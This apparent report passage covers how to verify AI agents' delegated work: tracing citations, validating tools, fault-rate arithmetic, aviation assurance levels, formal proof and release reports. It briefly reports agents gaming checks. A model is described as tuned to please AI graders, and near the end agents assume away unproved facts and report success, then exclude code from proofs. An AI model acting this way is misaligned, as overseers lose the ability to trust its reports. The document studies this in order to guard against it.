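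Choosing a research question is still harder for AI models than designing a study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare AI proposals with recent human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a well-written proposal is poor evidence of a promising idea.

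Having one model judge another's report is also risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but agents already exploit tests in the same way.

### Validating the tool instead of each result

When an agent produces too many results to check one by one, a reviewer may be able to check the tool that produces them instead. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, compare this to how a laboratory tests an analyser against reference standards and then uses it without rechecking it every time. This works if the machine always does the same task and the reference samples resemble the ones it will analyse.

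*An agentic framework for autonomous scientific discovery in cancer pathology* (Trost, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARK, a system of agents that invents ways to measure tumours in microscope images. One model proposes ideas, such as ways to measure how different cells are arranged, and another turns them into code. The system tries each piece of code on ten small image tiles and returns any error to an agent, which can revise the code up to three times. The system turned 99.2% of the proposed measurements into code that runs.

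Code that runs may still measure nothing of medical interest, so the researchers compared the measurements with patients' records. After they removed near-duplicates, 1,115 measurements remained. Even if none of these had a real connection to a disease, about 56 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance (1,115 × 0.05). The researchers corrected for this risk of false discoveries. They also built predictors on one group of patients and tested them on others.

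The predictors varied in quality, so each needs its own validation. One predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers that helps doctors choose a treatment. In new patients, it scored up to 0.933 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score for HER2, a marker in breast cancer, was only 0.725. Once a predictor has passed validation, a laboratory can keep its code fixed and apply it to similar patients without reviewing the code each time. Even the good predictors need tests on future patients before doctors can rely on them.

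Validating the tool doesn't work when the task keeps changing. SPARK worked only with a few types of cell and tissue that other software had already labelled. A general research agent gets a different task with every request, so no set of reference cases represents its work. Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating the fixed parts, such as an image analyser or a database search. But the agent decides which part to use and what input to give it, and nobody has validated that decision. An accurate analyser will give a misleading answer if the agent sends it the wrong patient's slide.

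Clear records of the intermediate steps make these decisions easier to review. Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer advice system that ties each step to a named source, so a doctor can check how the steps fit together without reading everything the model wrote. The model's explanation is less reliable than such a record because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### A ten-page report, claim by claim

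Suppose an agent delivers a ten-page market report on whether a bicycle company should start selling cargo bikes. One sentence reads, "Sales grew 44% a year after the 2022 subsidy, so the company should launch a family model next spring." It contains several claims that need different checks and relies on sales figures from a table elsewhere in the report.

| Claim | How to check it | Result in this example |
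|---|---|---|
| Shops sold 40,000 cargo bikes in 2022 and 57,600 in 2024 | Trace it: open the trade association's data and find both figures | Correct |
| Sales grew 44% a year | Recompute it from the two figures | Wrong: growth was 20% a year |
| The subsidy caused the growth | Trace it: find evidence that compares places with and without the subsidy | Unsupported: the cited article says only that sales rose afterwards |
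| The company should launch a family model next spring | Leave it to a person who knows the company's finances and plans | Open |

The agent mistook growth over two years for growth in one. Total growth is 57,600 / 40,000 − 1 = 44%, but the yearly rate is √1.44 − 1 = 20%. A program can repeat such calculations for every figure in the report if the agent provides its data and calculations with the text.

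Tracing claims to sources takes more judgement. A program can catch invented references by confirming that a page exists and contains a quotation, but such references have become rarer now that agents can search the web. Lotz and Wenzel cite research in which about a quarter to a half of the citations from current models with web search pointed to a real source on the right topic that did not support the claim. To catch this, someone has to compare the claim with the cited passage. A fresh agent can do a first pass if it sees only the claim and the passage, and a person can then read the passages behind the main conclusions.

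Checking a few citations at random can show whether the report has a widespread problem, but it will not find every bad one. Suppose the report has 60 citations and a person checks ten. If 15 of the 60 are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about 96%. If only three are bad, the chance falls to about 43%, and one of those three could support the report's main recommendation.

Agents can also split a document into claims and test some of them. *Agentic Discovery Transfer Enables Cross-Cancer Discovery at Scale* (Cheng, Shireman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the main findings from a cancer study, selects those it can test on another dataset, and runs the analyses. The system was applied to 121 studies. Such a test goes further than tracing a claim to its source, but a finding that fails in a different cancer may still be true of the original one.

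None of these checks will find something the agent left out. The cargo bike report could omit the largest competitor even if every claim in it were correct. The person who delegates the work can reduce this risk by listing the questions the report must answer before they read it. A separate search for contrary evidence also helps. Lotz and Wenzel had their agents look for counterarguments to each section of their own article. They then read every work they cited and found occasional errors, including one-sided summaries and incorrect author names.

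A person still needs to judge the recommendation, because current models are not dependable substitutes. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Before deciding, the person should see the corrected claims and know which of them the recommendation depends on. A launch that made sense with sales growing 44% a year may not make sense at 20%, especially if the subsidy might not have caused the growth.

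## Deciding which checks to require

No team has the resources to run every check on every piece of delegated work, so teams have to choose. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Half of the 203 respondents required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 38% relied on automated tests when they reviewed an agent's code, though tests are usually among the checks that take the least effort.

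### Four questions

The right checks can differ between parts of one program, so it helps to split the work up and ask four questions about each part:

1. How much harm would an undetected fault do? This depends on who would suffer, how soon someone would notice and whether anyone could undo the damage.
2. How precisely can anyone state what counts as correct? A proof needs a formal statement, and a test needs an oracle. If people can only recognise a good result when they see it, a person has to look.
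3. How stable is the specification? An agent may be able to redo a proof cheaply after each change, but a person still has to check the new formal statement.
4. What do each check and each false alarm cost, in people's time as well as computing?

The team can then start with the cheapest check that would catch a harmful fault, estimate how many faults would remain, and add checks until the next would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

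### The chance that accepted work is still faulty

Let p be the share of an agent's deliveries that are faulty before a check. The detection rate d is the share of faulty deliveries that the check rejects, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of correct deliveries that it rejects. A delivery is faulty and accepted with probability p(1 − d), and correct and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that an accepted delivery is faulty is therefore:

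P(faulty | accepted) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose an agent delivers 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty, and the check never rejects a correct one. If the check catches 85% of the faulty programs (d = 85%), it accepts 15 faulty programs and 900 correct ones, so 15/915, or about 1.6%, of the accepted programs are faulty. With d = 95%, the share is 5/905, or about 0.6%. On planted faults, Sion and April measured detection rates close to 85% for the builder's own tests and close to 95% for the two-phase verifier.

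| Faulty before the check | Faulty after it, d = 85% | Faulty after it, d = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 4.8% |

The starting fault rate matters at least as much as the check, but it is harder to know. Sion and April's builder delivered a correct program in all 15 runs. Even if the runs were independent, a true fault rate of 18% would produce that result 5% of the time. A team can get a better estimate from its own records by counting the deliveries it rejected for real faults and those it fixed later.

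False alarms mainly waste people's time. If a check rejects 8 of every 15 correct programs, as the two-phase verifier did, it accepts only 420 of the 900 correct ones. It still accepts 15 faulty programs, but now only 85 of the 565 programs it rejects are faulty. Someone who investigates the rejections will find a real fault in about one of every seven, and may start to dismiss rejections without looking.

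### When a second check helps

Now suppose that the team accepts only programs that pass two checks, each of which catches 85% of faults and raises no false alarms. If their misses are independent, the second check catches 85% of the 15 faulty programs that the first let through, leaving about two, or 0.25% of the accepted programs. If both checks miss exactly the same faults, all 15 remain and the share stays at 1.6%. If the second catches 40% of what the first missed, nine remain, or 1.0%.

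A team choosing a second check should therefore ask how many faults it would catch that the first one misses. The second check's overall detection rate can be misleading, because the same faults tend to be hard for every reviewer to find. Even when both checks miss the same faults, their false alarms can add up.

Tests and proofs also share a weakness if they come from the same specification. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) models this with a network of probabilities in which an error in the specification can affect the program, the tests and the proof. In that example, changing the proportion of successful tests had little effect on the estimated chance that the system was correct, and more effect on the estimated chance that the test oracle was correct.

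Suppose 80 of the 100 faulty programs in the 1,000 contain coding errors and the other 20 correctly implement a wrong specification. Proving that every program meets its specification would catch all 80 coding errors, a detection rate of 80%, but 20 of the 920 accepted programs, or 2.2%, would still be faulty. More tests based on the same specifications would not change that. A person who compared the specifications with the original requests and caught half of the 20 wrong ones would lower the faulty share to 1.1%.

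### When a check pays for itself

Let r be the fault rate that remains after earlier checks, and d the share of those remaining faults that a new check would catch. Let H be the harm from an undetected fault, c the cost of running the check and a the cost of investigating a false alarm. The new check is worth requiring if:

r × d × H > c + (1 − r) × f × a

Suppose that r is 1.6% and a new verifier would catch half of the remaining faults. It costs £100 to run and wrongly rejects 8 of every 15 correct programs, and each false alarm takes £200 of someone's time, so the right-hand side is about £205. The verifier is worth using if an undetected fault would cost £50,000, because it prevents £400 of harm on average, but not if a fault would cost £5,000, because it then prevents only £40.

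H should include harm to everyone affected. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) notes that the harm from bugs often falls on users, so a developer who counts only the company's losses will require too few checks. The formula also works poorly for deaths and other irreparable harm. In those cases it makes more sense to set a minimum standard of evidence for each level of harm.

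### How aviation scales evidence to risk

Aviation has such a standard, called DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that aircraft software complies with US safety regulations. A separate safety assessment first assigns the software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. The developer must then meet every objective for that level, such as showing that the code matches its requirements. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it. The numbers below are Rushby's; other counts give three fewer independent objectives at each of levels A to D.

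| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: for example, serious injuries | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: for example, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 5 |
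| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for 12 more of them. Teams that use agents can copy this by having someone independent repeat the important checks before adding new kinds of check.

For less critical software, Rushby prefers to keep all the claims in the argument that the system is safe and accept weaker evidence for them. Dropping a claim can break the argument, because other claims may depend on it. Rushby also prefers to weaken the evidence evenly, since the weakest evidence seems to limit the strength of the whole argument. For a low-risk agent task, this would mean keeping the list of claims but accepting a few example tests for each.

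The standard seems to have worked well for code. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incidents to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C and found that it relies on the separate safety process and on the requirements for the whole system. A team could therefore meet all 71 objectives and still miss a false assumption like the one about wheel pulses in Easterbrook's reverse-thrust example.

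In aviation, proof is one kind of evidence among several. DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project, explains that developers can now get credit for these methods without first justifying them as an alternative. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three of them to a flight guidance system: theorem proving, model checking, and abstract interpretation, a kind of static analysis that can cover every possible run of a program. Each produced evidence for particular objectives. The FAA does not allow developers to use DO-333 without DO-178C.

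### Three cases

The four questions lead to very different checks for a formatting script, a payment service and a parser that reads files from strangers.

| | Formatting script | Payment service | Parser exposed to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an undetected fault | Someone has to rerun a report | Customers pay twice or see each other's data | An attacker crashes or takes over the computer |
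| Precision of the specification | Partly a matter of taste | Precise for money, vague for screens | Usually precise, with a published format |
| Stability | Changes with the template | Core rules rarely change, but prices and policies do | Rarely changes |
| Worth proving | Nothing | One transaction per user and key | No invalid memory access, no endless loops, limited memory use, and output that follows the format |
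| Not worth proving | All of it | Screens, discounts and the bank's behaviour | Wording of error messages, and speed |

Suppose a script tidies the tables in a weekly report, 10% of such scripts are faulty, and a fault wastes £20 of someone's time. A perfect check would save £2 on average, which pays for a few automatic tests but not for ten minutes of review. Sion and April likewise suggest that example tests are enough for a formatting utility. The main danger is that the script changes a figure or overwrites the original file. Running it on a copy would protect the original, and comparing the numbers before and after would catch any changed figures.

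The payment service needs stronger evidence for its core rule, which is short, stable and expensive to break. The team could model check the design with several copies of the service and prove the function that decides whether to charge. A separate verifier could then test the whole program. For access checks, Sion and April suggest requiring tests that kill every mutant. A proof about the service can't establish how the bank behaves, so the team should state its assumptions about the bank and regularly compare its records with the bank's. Discounts may change every month, so property-based tests suit them better than proofs. People should try the screens themselves.

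Random tests give much weaker assurance for the parser, because an attacker chooses the input. A fault that appears on one file in a trillion is still dangerous if someone can construct that file. de Moura lists parsers among the first components to verify, along with cryptography, core libraries, storage engines and compilers. A team with limited time can start by proving that the parser never crashes or reads invalid memory, which needs very little specification. Proving that it interprets each message correctly takes more work, but agents have done it. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada designed for proof. The prover showed that, in the code that reads certificates and web requests, the decoded pieces match the grammar of the format.

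The code around the parser still needs fuzzing, as the crash in lean-zip's unproved archive reader showed. The team should also exchange messages with other programs that use the same format, in case the specification doesn't match the standard.

### How far proof will replace tests

Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software development. So far, bugs in most systems have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. For example, seL4, a verified operating system kernel, had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a day of work and 23 lines of proof per line of C. If agents make proofs cheap, many more programs will be worth proving. Kleppmann would rather have a proof of AI-written code than have people review it.

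De Moura also expects verified software to become normal. One proposal is meant to reduce the work of writing specifications. A person and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, then the AI writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. De Moura argues that verified components are easier to combine because each comes with a precise statement of what the others can rely on. He still describes tests and proofs as complementary.

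Tolmach and Klaus accept that proofs are becoming easier to produce, but argue that most of the difficulty now lies in deciding what to prove. To verify a queue shared by several threads, for instance, someone must first decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations another thread can interrupt. Tolmach and Klaus also cite seL4, but emphasise the years of expert work on its specification. Kleppmann concedes that specifications will become the challenge, but thinks that writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand.

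Philipp's project provides evidence for both sides. The agents' software passed 49,280 separate proof checks. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable version, while the agents needed about six hours of supervision. That is 40 times less human time, or about 20 times less if it includes review and preparing the agents' instructions. This is only one comparison, but it is consistent with the low cost of the proofs that Serbanuta and colleagues obtained.

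Most of those checks established less than full correctness, however. For every post-quantum encryption scheme and every complete communication protocol, the prover showed only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows. Two serious faults passed every proof:

- The FrodoKEM code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Official test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake.
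- The code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, combined two values in the wrong order when it created encryption keys. The connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.

A fuller specification could have covered both faults, but someone would have had to think of the missing properties.

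Critics also warn that formal code can be sloppy. Philipp's agents duplicated code and wrote some comments that did not match it. When one agent could not complete a proof, it set the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned this, an agent excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead. Some exclusions were legitimate, so a person had to judge them.

There is strong evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce when the specification already exists, but much weaker evidence that most software will have a specification worth proving code against. Agents still leave important clauses out of formal specifications, and people often neglect even ordinary ones. Proofs will therefore probably spread first to components like parsers and encryption, where the specification is stable and much simpler than an efficient program. They will make less difference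 to applications whose specification would be as long as the code. Even a fully proved component will need tests of its speed, its assumptions and its behaviour with other programs.

### What a release report should contain

The person who accepts the work needs to see what each required check established. Sion and April propose a report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and gives the evidence, how strong it is and what it doesn't cover. They reject a single trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different evidence into one number. Philipp also separates properties that the team has proved from those it has checked with other automatic tools or tested against independent programs.

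A report on the payment service might include these entries:

| Claim | Status | Evidence | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design allows at most one transaction per user and key | Partially verified | A model checker explored every state with three copies and two keys | Four or more copies |
| The program charges once when a customer logs in again and retries | Partially verified | 2,000 generated sequences passed, and the tests killed all 40 mutants of the key lookup | Sequences the generator cannot produce |
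| The message parser never reads invalid memory | Verified | A proof that two kernels accepted in a clean build | The network code that calls the parser |
| Users can see only their own receipts | Violated | A search returned another customer's receipt | Nothing else tested until the repair |
| The service handles an empty key correctly | Not verified | None, because the specification does not define the correct result | The whole claim |

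The report should identify the exact versions of the program, specification and tools, since a result may not hold after any of them changes. It should also list the assumptions behind each proof, any code excluded from it, and any tests the builder disputes. These details would have exposed both ways Philipp's agents avoided difficult proofs.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using automatic monitoring to direct people to the cases that need judgement, while a named person remains responsible for the decision. For this release, that person should block the program until the builder fixes the receipt search. They must also decide what an empty key means and whether to accept the risk of running four copies. If they accept it, the report should record their reasons, so the team knows what to reconsider when it adds a fifth copy or discovers a double charge.
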